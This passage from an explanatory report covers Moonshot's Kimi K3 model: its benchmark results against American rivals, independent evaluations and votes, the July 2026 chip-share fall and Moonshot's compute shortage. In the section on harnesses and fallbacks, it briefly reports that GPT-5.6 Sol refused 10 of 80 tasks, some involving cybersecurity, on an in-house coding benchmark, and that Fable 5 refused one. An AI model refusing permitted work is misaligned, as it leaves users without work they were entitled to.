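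GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that are difficult even for people with doctorates in other fields. All six models score between 91.0 and 94.1, a difference of about six questions, so the test no longer separates them well.

K3 does worse on harder scientific questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 questions by specialists in many disciplines, K3 scores nearly ten points below Fable 5 without tools. Tools add 12.5 points to K3's score, more than they add to Fable 5's or Opus 4.8's, but both Claude models still score higher. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, K3's score is less than three quarters of Sol's. Moonshot named research-level reasoning as the main area for improvement, according to Neurohive.

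OfficeQA Pro tests whether an agent can find answers in a large collection of PDFs. Moonshot supplied the pages only as images, so the models could not simply search the text. Fable 5 scored clearly highest, and K3, Sol and Opus 4.8 scored within a point of one another.

### Harnesses and fallbacks

In its programming tests, Moonshot usually ran K3 and its American rivals in their own developers' harnesses, which can favour some models. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, compares Fable 5 and K3 in a shared harness, Terminus 2, and in their developers' harnesses. In Terminus 2, Fable 5 scores 96.4 and K3 scores 86.1. In their developers' harnesses, Fable 5 drops to 91.9 and K3 rises to 91.0, which narrows the gap from 10.3 points to 0.9.

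That test is very different from programming, and there is little evidence that Kimi Code raised K3's programming scores. K3's DeepSWE score was almost the same in an independent harness. On Kimi Code Bench 2.0, Moonshot's in-house programming test, K3 scored 72.9 in Kimi Code and 73.7 in Claude Code.

The fallbacks are harder to correct for. On SWE-Marathon, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 35% of the tasks, far more often than in ordinary use. But Opus 4.8 scored 40.0 when it did all the tasks itself, five points more than Fable 5 with fallbacks, so substituting the weaker model does not by itself explain the low score. Changing models partway through a long task may have lowered the score, or the gap may be due to chance, since it amounts to one task in 20.

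Agents' Last Exam has the same problem. K3 leads Fable 5 by 28.3 to 25.7, but 40% of Fable 5's tasks went to a weaker model, and Fable 5 ran below its highest reasoning effort. These results are still useful to customers, because Anthropic's paying users get the fallbacks too, but they are less useful for judging what Fable 5 could do without fallbacks.

Refusals also lowered Sol's score on Kimi Code Bench 2.0, which includes some cybersecurity tasks. Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks and scored 64.8. If the refused tasks counted as zero, its average on the other 70 was about 74, slightly above K3's 72.9 on the full set. Fable 5 still came first with 76.9, despite 13 fallbacks and one refusal. Sol came first on PerceptionBench, the other in-house test in the table, which measures basic visual perception. Moonshot also reported consistent gains for K3 on internal office-work tests that are not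 in the table.

### How far Moonshot's ranking holds

Moonshot ranked K3 behind two models and ahead of the rest. The count below compares K3 with each other model on every test in Moonshot's table for which both have a score. Where Moonshot gives results with and without tools, the count uses the result with tools.

| Rival | Tests | Kimi K3 ahead | Level | Kimi K3 behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
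| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 15 | 0 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 30 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 | 43 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 41 | 2 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 |

K3 is behind in only three of its 117 comparisons with the three lower-ranked models. Opus 4.8 beats it on Humanity's Last Exam and, by 0.6 points, on OfficeQA Pro, and GPT-5.5 beats it on CritPt. K3 beats all three models on all nine programming tests. Its lead is least consistent in reasoning and knowledge, where AA-LCR, which requires reasoning over long documents, is the only one of the four tests on which K3 beats every lower-ranked model with a score.

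Moonshot wrote that K3 trails GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 has the higher score on 30 tests, more than two thirds of the total. Eight of those leads are smaller than one point, and the one on Kimi Code Bench is partly due to Sol's refusals. Moonshot also chose the tests, and a different selection could favour Sol. Sol's leads include nearly nine points on CritPt and more than four on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a desktop computer. Moonshot did not explain how it ranked the models overall. It may have given these two tests more weight, or it may have been thinking of everyday use, where it acknowledged a noticeable gap.

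At least ten rows of the table, including GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, come entirely from outside leaderboards, and they show much the same pattern. On those ten tests, K3 beats Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 every time, Sol on seven and Fable 5 on three.

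## Independent tests of Kimi K3

Artificial Analysis first tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's API, because the weights were not yet available, and published the results on 17 July, the day after the launch. It placed K3 third on its Intelligence Index. Over the following months it also tested the model on office work, law, science and programming. Other outside results came from Vals AI and from users' votes on the Arena website.

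### The Intelligence Index

The Index is a weighted average of nine tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 in June, it gave half the weight to three tests of agents.

| Test | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Producing work documents in 44 occupations | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Completing tasks by typing commands | 16% |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Customer support for a financial company | 14% |
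| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist questions in many disciplines | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | Recalling facts, and declining to guess | 12% |
| SciCode | Programming for laboratory science | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 6% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning across long documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 6% |

The firm also reports a cost per task, which is the total cost of running the Index divided by the number of tasks. The calculation includes the discount for cached input.

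| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.9 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.1 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.7 | $1.80 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.1 | $0.32 |

Artificial Analysis called K3 comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which is fair given that K3 leads Opus by only 1.4 points. Most scores moved by less than a point when Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer grading model in August, but a change of that size could still shrink K3's lead over Opus considerably. It would matter much less to K3's six-point lead over GLM-5.2.

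K3 cost about half as much per task as Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Fable 5. Its list prices are 40% to 50% lower than Sol's, but it was only 10% cheaper per task, probably because it used more tokens. K3 used about 132 million output tokens for the whole Index, compared with 166 million for its predecessor, K2.6. But Moonshot had raised the output price from $4 to $15 per million tokens, so the output cost nearly $2,000 for K3 and about $660 for K2.6.

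K3 fell from third to fourth on the Index after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, so reports differ on its rank. Opus 5 scored 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), while K3's score did not change. The three models above K3 all came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

On AA-Omniscience, K3 answered 46% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 33% for K2.6. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either got wrong or declined to answer. Out of every 100 questions, K3 got about 46 right and 28 wrong and declined 26, while K2.6 got 33 right and 26 wrong and declined 41. Most of K3's extra answers were correct, but it also gave slightly more wrong ones. Opus 5 had almost the same hallucination rate, 50%. K3's rate is much higher at low reasoning effort, where Artificial Analysis puts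 it at about 77% on a revised set of questions.

### AA-Briefcase

K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, which tests the kind of work an analyst or consultant might do over several weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks in four projects covering data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. Specialists from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group helped write the tasks. The agent must produce files such as a financial model, a board presentation or a design mock-up.

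A model must find the information it needs across nearly 2,000 files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of the files contradict one another. The tasks, files and grading criteria are private, so they are unlikely to have been in a model's training data.

The agent works on an isolated computer with no internet access. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has one tool for running commands and code, and another for viewing images if the model can process them. Python and the usual office and document software are installed. The agent has up to 500 turns, each a single round of output and tool use, and ends by submitting its files or explaining why the task is impossible. It cannot ask questions. Every model runs in the same harness, the firm's open-source Stirrup.

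Other language models grade submissions in two ways. For the rubric, a judge checks one submission against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether it used the right evidence and reached the right conclusion. For analysis and presentation, a judge compares two models' submissions for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. Each kind of grading has a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and one panel member decides each check or comparison. The firm uses mixed panels because a judge may favour work from its own model family. Moonshot has no model on the panels, so any remaining bias of this kind would be more likely to hurt K3 than help it.

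Artificial Analysis then finds the ratings that make all these wins and losses most likely. It also turns the rubric results into matches by comparing how two models did, and combines the three kinds of match into a single Elo score. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their matches, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

The scores below are from 23 July, as Moonshot AI cited them from the firm's leaderboard. The last column assumes the usual scale.

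| Model | AA-Briefcase Elo | Expected share of matches K3 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1583 | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 1548 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1495 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1354 | 75% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1260 | 84% |

Artificial Analysis' ratings shift a little as it adds models and comparisons. Two days earlier, it had K3 at 1543 and Fable 5 at 1574. Most margins of error on its current leaderboard, *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, are about ten points either way. If the margins were similar in July, K3's second place was fairly secure. The firm has since changed how it fits the ratings, so the July figures are not comparable with those for later models. K3's rating on the new scale is 1496.

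K3 passed 51% of the rubric checks, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for Sol. It scored 1754 for analysis, about level with Fable 5's 1744, but only 1471 for presentation, against Sol's 1660. At that gap, judges would prefer Sol's presentation about three times in four. In the June tests, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had the best presentation scores. They looked at their own finished pages 21 and 12 times per task, respectively, much more often than lower-scoring models did.

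A 51% pass rate also leaves a lot of work for a human. When the benchmark came out, Fable 5 had the highest pass rate but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks.

K3 was slow and not especially cheap. The table combines Artificial Analysis' July results with those in its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which tested Opus 5 at several levels of reasoning effort.

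| Model | Elo | Cost per task | Turns | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, max effort | 1720 | $17.79 | 103 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 1606 | $10.41 | 76 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1574 | $22.30 | 67 | about 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 1543 | $10.57 | 83 | 56 |

K3 wrote an average of 120,000 tokens per task, nearly three times as many as K2.6. At $15 per million, those tokens cost only $1.80 of the $10.57. Nearly all the rest must have gone to input, most of which was probably the same session resent at each of the 83 turns. The output does explain the time, since writing 120,000 tokens takes about 49 minutes at 41 tokens a second, the speed Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Kimi K3* gives for K3.

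For its first week, K3 offered nearly the quality of Fable 5 on this work for less than half the cost, though it took longer. From 24 July, Opus 5 at high effort did better than K3 for about the same cost and in less than half the time. K3 also cost more per task than Opus 4.8, although it cost less on the Intelligence Index, where the tasks are generally shorter.

### Office, finance and legal work

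GDPval-AA v2 has the largest weight in the Index. It uses 220 tasks, published by OpenAI, from occupations in the main sectors of the American economy. Unlike in AA-Briefcase, the agent can search the web. It has up to 250 turns. A panel of language models compares pairs of submissions without knowing which models wrote them. On 23 July, Fable 5 had 1747 points, Sol 1736, K3 1686, Opus 4.8 1593 and GLM-5.2 1510. K2.6 had scored 1190.

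Human experts' work is set at 1000 on this scale, so K3's score implies that its documents would beat an expert's 98% of the time. That figure is doubtful because language models judge the work and may value qualities that an employer wouldn't. The tasks are also public, so developers could have trained on them. The differences between models are more informative. Sol leads K3 by 50 points here, but K3 leads Sol by 53 on AA-Briefcase, so neither is clearly better at office work overall.

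K3 came first on the firm's version of AutomationBench, with 53%. The firm uses 657 private tasks and gives partial credit based on how many of a task's objectives the model achieves. The model gets no credit for a task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. Partial credit may be one reason the firm's scores are so much higher than those Moonshot reported for the public tasks.

Vals AI tests models on professional work. According to *Investing in Vals* by a16z, an investor in the company, Vals recruits specialists to turn their everyday tasks into benchmarks and builds automatic graders for the results. Moonshot AI included three of Vals's finance and law tests in the table it published with the model's weights.

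| Model | CorpFin v2 | Finance Agent v2 | Legal Research Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 71.8 | 56.3 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 71.6 | 54.4 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.4 | 53.8 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.7 | 53.9 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 40.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.1 | 49.7 | 31.3 |

K3 ranks second on both finance tests, although it and Sol are only 0.6 points apart on Finance Agent. It ranks third in legal research, clearly behind Fable 5 and Sol and about level with Opus 4.8. On all three tests, it scores far above GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model.

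K3's scores for legal work depend heavily on what counts as success. On Harvey LAB-AA, in which agents draft legal documents, K3 met 94.6% of the individual criteria, the highest of the six models. Artificial Analysis later introduced version 1.1, which gives credit only if a judge passes the work on every criterion and it contains no material hallucination. K3 scores 5.3% on that version. The second score would be more useful to a law firm that has to check every document before it goes out.

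### Votes on Arena

On Arena, a user types a request, two models answer it, and the user votes for the answer they prefer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to Contrary Research, and turns the votes into Elo-style scores. In the front-end coding ranking, the models build web pages and other user interfaces.

K3 took first place there on 16 July with 1,679 points, ahead of Fable 5 with 1,631 and Sol with 1,618, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. It also came first in six of the seven front-end categories. Moonshot's K2.7 Code had ranked 19th in June, according to an Arena announcement relayed in traeai's *Kimi-K2.7-Code lands as the #3 open model in the Code Arena*. On the usual scale, K3's 48-point lead means that users would choose its page over Fable 5's about 57 times in 100.

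Votes are a good way to judge web pages, because a page has to appeal to the people who use it. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, which describes a related Arena ranking, lists the relevant skills as any that help make an attractive application that works as the user intended. But voters try the result only briefly, so they are unlikely to notice a security hole or code that is hard for other programmers to maintain. Few will be testing a program with thousands of files.

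The first-day score was also preliminary. Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry method, which can be less reliable when some models have many more votes than others, and a newly added model usually has few. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which researchers gave several rating systems part of the votes from Arena and another collection, then checked their rankings against the remaining votes. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Fable 5's record was short too, because Arena had recalculated that model's coding score using only votes from 1 July onwards, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

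Voters' habits also affect the scores. Arena found that in battles that began as ordinary chats, voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both in its text, vision, search and document rankings.

In *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Ji and Pedone took the front-end result as a hint that the gap between China and the United States could be closing faster than expected. Building web pages is a narrow basis for that conclusion, and K3 placed lower in Arena's general text ranking. Notebookcheck put it in the top ten, while *Kimi K3 leads front-end development as Claude dominates Arena AI rankings*, from 0dev, listed it as 11th overall with 1,485 points and eighth for coding. Fable 5 led overall with 1,508. With a 23-point gap,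 K3 would win about 47% of its match-ups with Fable 5.

### Harder tests from August onwards

By autumn K3's score on the Intelligence Index had fallen to 44, level with Grok 4.6, and its cost per task had risen to $2.00, because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests it ran on the same model. In the firm's runs, K3 completes 85.0% of the tasks in the older Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 12.6% of those in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder set of 66 tasks developed by Stanford researchers and others. The old version had a weight of 16% and contributed 13.6 points to K3's July score, while the new one has a weight of 10% and contributes 1.3. Artificial Analysis had also increased the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 45% of the Index.

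K3 also scores below 50% on several other recent benchmarks, some built by academics and some by companies. The scores come from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | What it requires | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research tasks set by scientists in five fields | 8.1% |
| MLCR-AA | Combining information from long medical records | 21.7% |
| GDP.pdf | Meeting every criterion on questions about long professional documents | 22.0% |
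| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 refined questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 26.9% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 difficult physics problems | 40.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Code changes that a project's maintainers would accept | 43.6% |

These scores don't change K3's position relative to its July rivals, because the newer tests would be harder for them too. But they show that K3, with an Index score of 57, still couldn't do a lot of difficult work. The change of harness may also have lowered K3's results on the terminal tests, because Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science use mini-swe-agent, a very simple harness that never shortens or summarises the session. K3 scored lower outside its own harness on JFinBench, the Japanese financial test.

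### Comparison with Moonshot's figures

Outsiders who repeated Moonshot's simpler tests got similar results. Artificial Analysis and Moonshot AI both scored K3 at 93.5% on GPQA Diamond. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, Artificial Analysis scored it at 81% and Moonshot at 81.6%. Artificial Analysis gave K3 46.9% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, while Moonshot reported 43.5% for the full exam. Both also ranked K3 first on AutomationBench, though they used different tasks.

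The Index also supports Moonshot's statement that K3 trails Fable 5 and Sol overall, even though K3 beats Sol on most of the tests in Moonshot's table. Sol scores higher on the Index partly because it leads on GDPval-AA, which counts for a fifth of the total, and leads by nearly nine points on CritPt. The Index gives weaker support to the claim that K3 consistently outperforms the other models. K3 beats Opus 4.8 on 43 of the 45 tests in Moonshot's table, many of them by small margins, but leads it by only 1.4 points on the Index.

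Independent results differ most clearly from Moonshot's on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Moonshot reported 88.3 for K3 using Kimi Code, slightly above the 88.0 that Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 using Terminus 2 with at least two hours for every task. In the same Terminus 2 set-up, K3 scored 85.0, three points below Fable 5 and almost level with Opus 4.8 at 84.6.

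## The fall in technology shares after the launch

Technology shares fell around the world on 17 July, the first full trading day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Investors feared that a cheaper model almost as good as the best American ones would reduce spending on chips. Chip shares had already been sliding for more than three weeks, and K3 intensified the slide, as onvista's German headline, *Neue China-KI verstärkt Kursrutsch bei Chip-Aktien* (2026), reported. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article, less accurately blamed K3 for setting off the sell-off.

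### Chip shares before the launch

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, the usual measure of American chip shares, follows 30 chipmakers and suppliers. At its highest point in the first half of 2026 it had doubled, according to the Taiwanese report *費半入熊市！19檔科技7月遭血洗跌逾25% Sandisk、美光最慘* (鉅亨網, 2026). It reached a record on 22 June, and chip shares then fell in three of the next four weeks. According to 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026), Ryan Detrick, chief market strategist at the investment firm Carson Group, thought chip shares had simply risen too fast and were returning to reasonable prices.

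On 16 July the index fell 4.3%. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had just announced a record quarterly profit but had also raised its planned investment for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Investors wondered how long spending on that scale could last, according to 金融界's *美股“AI信仰”遭遇严峻考验* (2026). Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.4% after news reports that it had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model by several months. AsiaOne's *Slumping AI stocks drag down markets around the world* (2026), an Associated Press report on the day's trading, does not mention K3.

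South Korean shares had an even rougher week, because two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, dominate the country's main index, the Kospi. The Kospi fell 8.9% in one session, rose 6.2% on 15 July and fell 6.4% on 16 July, when South Korea's central bank raised interest rates for the first time since 2023. None of these moves could have been a reaction to K3, because Moonshot launched it on 17 July Beijing time, which was no earlier than noon on 16 July in New York and long after the Seoul market had closed.

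Many South Koreans had bought shares with borrowed money. When prices fall, a broker can issue a margin call, which is a demand for more cash, and sell these investors' shares if they don't pay. A Goldman Sachs trader told clients on 16 July that 1.2 million small investors in South Korea, more than 3% of the country's adults, had received margin calls. Brokers had closed out about 350,000 accounts that week. 第一财经's *费城半导体指数跌入熊市，日本股王一个月腰斩* (2026) reported these figures and added that many institutions blamed the fall more on too many investors holding the same shares than on weakness in the chip business.

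### From 17 July to the end of the month

| Date | Asia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Seoul −6.4%, Tokyo −2.8%, Shanghai −1.8% | Nasdaq −1.5%, chip index −4.3% |
| 17 July | Taipei −6.5%, Tokyo −4%, Shanghai −3%, Seoul closed | Nasdaq −1.4%, chip index −1.6% |
| 20 July | Seoul −4.5% | Nasdaq +0.5% in the morning |
| 21 July | – | Nasdaq +1.3% |
| 28 July | – | Nasdaq −0.2% |
| 29 or 30 July | – | Chip index +8% |
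| 31 July | Seoul +13% | Chip index lost an early gain of 5% |

The closing figures for 17 July come from Choe's Associated Press report, *The sell-off for AI stars worsens, while oil prices keep jumping* (2026). Some accounts also include a fall of more than 6% in South Korean shares that day. One is *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026), a CNN article reposted by ChinaTechNews. But Seoul's market was closed on 17 July for a public holiday, so the figure is probably from the day before.

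TSMC fell 7.3% in Taipei. In Tokyo, the memory-chip maker Kioxia fell 16%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. Losses were smaller in New York, where Nvidia closed down 2.2% and Apple briefly overtook it as the most valuable American company. Micron, another memory-chip maker, traded between 5.8% down and 3.2% up before closing 0.5% lower. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) described buyers returning to chip shares late in the day.

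The chip index lost 10% over the week, its largest weekly fall since April 2025. It closed 21% below its June record, which put it in a bear market (a fall of 20% or more). A day earlier, 金融界 had reported a loss of more than 22%, probably because it measured from a different peak.

South Korea's Kospi fell 4.5% when trading resumed on 20 July (Associated Press, *World shares are mixed and South Korea's Kospi drops 4.5%*, 2026). American chip shares began to recover the same day. Sandisk, which had lost 29% the week before, rose 3.9% in early trading (Choe, *Wall Street steadies as AI stocks recover*, 2026). The recovery continued on 21 July, but on 28 July chip shares were falling worldwide again, and the Nasdaq at one point stood 9.3% below its June record (ChinaTechNews, *Wall Street's flip from AI to less-loved stocks accelerates*, 2026).

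The American chip index then rose 8% in one session, and Microsoft gained $450 billion in market value. On 31 July South Korean shares rose 13%, triggering an automatic trading halt, according to headlines listed with 每日经济新闻's *美股AI硬件个股快速走弱 费城半导体指数回吐5%涨幅而转跌* (2026). Investors were buying chip shares again only a few days after Moonshot had made K3 easier to obtain by releasing its weights.

### How much of the fall K3 caused

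K3 can account for only a small part of the fall in American chip shares. The chip index lost 1.6% on 17 July, but before trading began that day it had already lost about 8.5% that week and was almost 20% below its June record. Even if K3 caused all of that day's loss, it would explain little more than one percentage point of the 21% drop from the peak. Some of the selling on the afternoon of 16 July could also have been a reaction to the launch, but the reported reasons for that day's fall were the ones already given.

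There was other bad news on 17 July. Oil rose 4.6% to $88.10 a barrel as the United States widened its air strikes on Iran, which renewed fears of inflation and higher interest rates. Netflix shares fell 7.3% after a disappointing forecast.

The effect may have been larger in Asia, where Taipei fell 6.5% and Tokyo 4%, their biggest falls of the two days after the launch. But investors there were also reacting to the previous night's fall in New York, which happened after Asian markets had closed, so these figures are upper limits on K3's effect that day.

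A drop of this size is also fairly common for chip shares. The chip index had fallen by more than 20% six times in the previous ten years, compared with twice for the broader S&P 500, according to Dow Jones Market Data. Kevin Gordon, a strategist at Charles Schwab, told 第一财经 that investors were taking profits and moving money out of chips, and that he did not see the fall as an especially dangerous sign.

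### Why investors thought a cheaper model could hurt chipmakers

K3 performed nearly as well as Fable 5 at a much lower list price, and many tasks don't need the best model. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, already used Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and, to save money, Moonshot's for simpler ones. If many more companies did this, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to lower their prices or lose customers. They would then have less money for computing power, and the companies that build data centres for them would order fewer chips.

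Chip orders could also fall if AI needed less computing. Chinese developers usually design their models to run on limited hardware, partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. If those models can compete with American ones, the same work might require fewer chips than investors expected.

Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, said investors in Tokyo and Taipei spent 17 July doubting "whether AI capex will ever pay off" (capex is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres). He said each free, top-quality model weakened the assumption that it would, whatever country the model came from (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade*, 2026).

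High expectations made chip shares sensitive to such doubts. Analysts expected chip companies' quarterly profits to be 131% higher than a year earlier. When a share price is based on expected years of rapid growth, it can fall sharply if investors come to think that growth will end even a little sooner. David Russell of the trading platform TradeStation asked whether the growth would continue for another one to three quarters.

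A lower price does not necessarily mean less computing, which weakens this reasoning. Moonshot may accept a smaller profit on each token, or pay less for staff and electricity. Outsiders do not know Fable 5's size, so they cannot tell whether K3 needs fewer chips for the same task.

### Why demand for chips might grow instead

Demand for chips depends on how many tasks people give to AI and how much computing each task needs. If the computing per task fell by half, the number of tasks would have to double to keep demand the same, and if the number tripled, demand would rise by half. Economists call a rise in demand caused by greater efficiency the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

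Charu Chanana, chief investment strategist at Saxo Markets, argued that a capable, cheaper open model lowers the cost of building applications and could speed up the use of AI in programming, customer service and industry. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, expected AI hardware suppliers, especially those in networking and memory, to remain the biggest winners.

Stanley Tang, a portfolio manager at Sumitomo Mitsui DS Asset Management, also favoured memory makers, because there are so few of them and because popular models like Kimi could spread the use of agents. K3's size partly supports this view. Each provider needs at least enough memory to hold the whole model, but one copy can serve many customers, so the size of the weights does not by itself make demand for memory grow with use. The records that the model keeps of long sessions do take up more memory as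 more people use it.

Lango (2026), in *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3*, pointed to Moonshot's shortage of chips soon after the launch as a sign that cheaper models increase demand. The shortage shows that K3 needs a lot of hardware, but it is weaker evidence about the world market, because export controls can leave a Chinese company short of chips even when others have plenty.

There was also evidence that the leading American developers still wanted more computing power. On 17 July 财联社 relayed a report that Anthropic was in early talks to rent about $10 billion of computing power from Meta over two years. But Anthropic had proposed the deal in June, so the talks aren't evidence of how K3 affected its plans.

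Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, called the fall in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft shares "misplaced" because he did not believe that American companies or government agencies would adopt Chinese open-weight models to save money. He may be right about government agencies, but DoorDash was already using Moonshot's models, and Cursor had built one of its main products on Kimi K2.5.

Cheaper AI has probably increased use, but nobody can tell from two weeks of share prices whether it increased use enough. Answering that would require figures for how much computing each task uses and how much customers' use changed after prices fell.

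### Comparison with DeepSeek's R1

Investors had been through a similar scare in January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, and American technology shares plunged on 27 January. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value that day, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

| | 27 January 2025 | 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17% | −2.2% |
| Chip index | −9.2% | −1.6% |
| Nasdaq | −3.1% | −1.4% |

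K3 and R1 were both open-weight models from Chinese start-ups, and both came close to the best American models despite the export controls. But R1 gave investors much better reasons to expect lower demand for chips. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost less than $6 million. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, under 4% of the $60 OpenAI charged for its comparable o1 model. K3's output price is 30% of Fable 5's, and in Artificial Analysis's tests K3 cost only 10% less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 is also about four times the size of R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

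Market conditions before the two falls also differed. In July 2026 chip shares had already lost almost a fifth of their value, so some of the investors most likely to sell had probably done so. Investors also knew that technology shares had recovered from the earlier scare. Nvidia regained about 9% the day after that fall, and technology shares soon resumed their rise after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments of many billions of dollars, according to InternetUA.

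The recovery in July 2026 was less direct, because chip shares fell again in the last week of the month before they jumped. That does not mean K3 did more lasting damage than R1, since worries about high prices and returns on AI spending existed before K3 and continued after it.

### Rival developers, Chinese chipmakers and the $314 billion estimate

K3's effect was clearest in the shares of Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model. The shares fell nearly 30% in Hong Kong on 17 July, according to 中财网's *Moonshot K3模型性能逼近美顶尖AI 低价震撼市场芯片股大跌* (2026), and almost 40% over two sessions. Z.ai sells access to models, not chips, and K3 had just overtaken its main product. Tang warned that some models could become worthless because a better one is always coming.

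Moonshot was not publicly traded, but shares in some of its investors fell after the launch. In American trading on 17 July, Tencent and Meituan lost more than 3% and Alibaba more than 2%. Alibaba's shares rose on 20 July after it launched a preview of its own new model, Qwen3.8 Max.

Shares in Chinese chipmakers rose on 20 July as investors bet that competition among Chinese developers would increase spending on domestic hardware. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, gained as much as 5.4% in Shanghai. It was not yet clear what chips Moonshot had used to develop K3. The wider market for Chinese technology shares was weak, and the indexes for the country's two stock-market boards for young growth companies each lost more than 20% in July.

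Tony Sycamore, a market analyst at the trading firm IG, said that $314 billion had disappeared from valuation estimates, apparently IG's own, for OpenAI and Anthropic. This was the largest figure connected with the launch. Neither company had publicly traded shares at the time, so an estimate had to be based on other prices, such as those of private sales of existing shares, contracts that let traders bet on a company's future value, or shares in similar listed companies. An analyst works out what such a price implies for the value of the whole company, before and after an event. If the contracts implied a value of $1 trillion on Thursday and $900 billion on Friday, the estimated loss would be $100 billion, even if only a few million dollars had changed hands.

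Sycamore's method is not public, so the $314 billion is best taken as a rough sign of how traders felt. OpenAI and Anthropic did not lose that money, and neither had sold shares at the lower value.

### The autumn falls

*Asian stocks mostly decline as AI shares tumble* (Lai, 2026) reports that the American stock market recovered and reached an all-time high in October. AI shares then fell sharply several times, but those falls were attributed to other causes.

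On 22 October the Nasdaq was down 2.8% during trading. Associated Press' *Worldwide drops for AI stocks send Wall Street toward its worst day* (2026) cited oil at more than $112 a barrel, high share prices and the cost of financing data centres. On 5 November the chip index fell as much as 11.2%, and Nvidia lost 9%. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction, and they also worried about financing and returns on AI spending, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The index was then at its lowest in more than six months, and therefore below its July low.

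Technology shares fell again on 25 November, with the Nasdaq down almost 4% by late morning. Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026) cited new American tariffs, the prospect of higher interest rates and continuing doubts about AI spending.

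## The shortage of computing capacity and the chips behind Kimi K3

Moonshot was running short of chips while investors worried that K3 would reduce demand for them. On the evening of Sunday 19 July, Beijing time, it stopped selling new consumer subscriptions to Kimi. Requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and nearly reached the limit of its existing hardware.

### The pause in subscriptions

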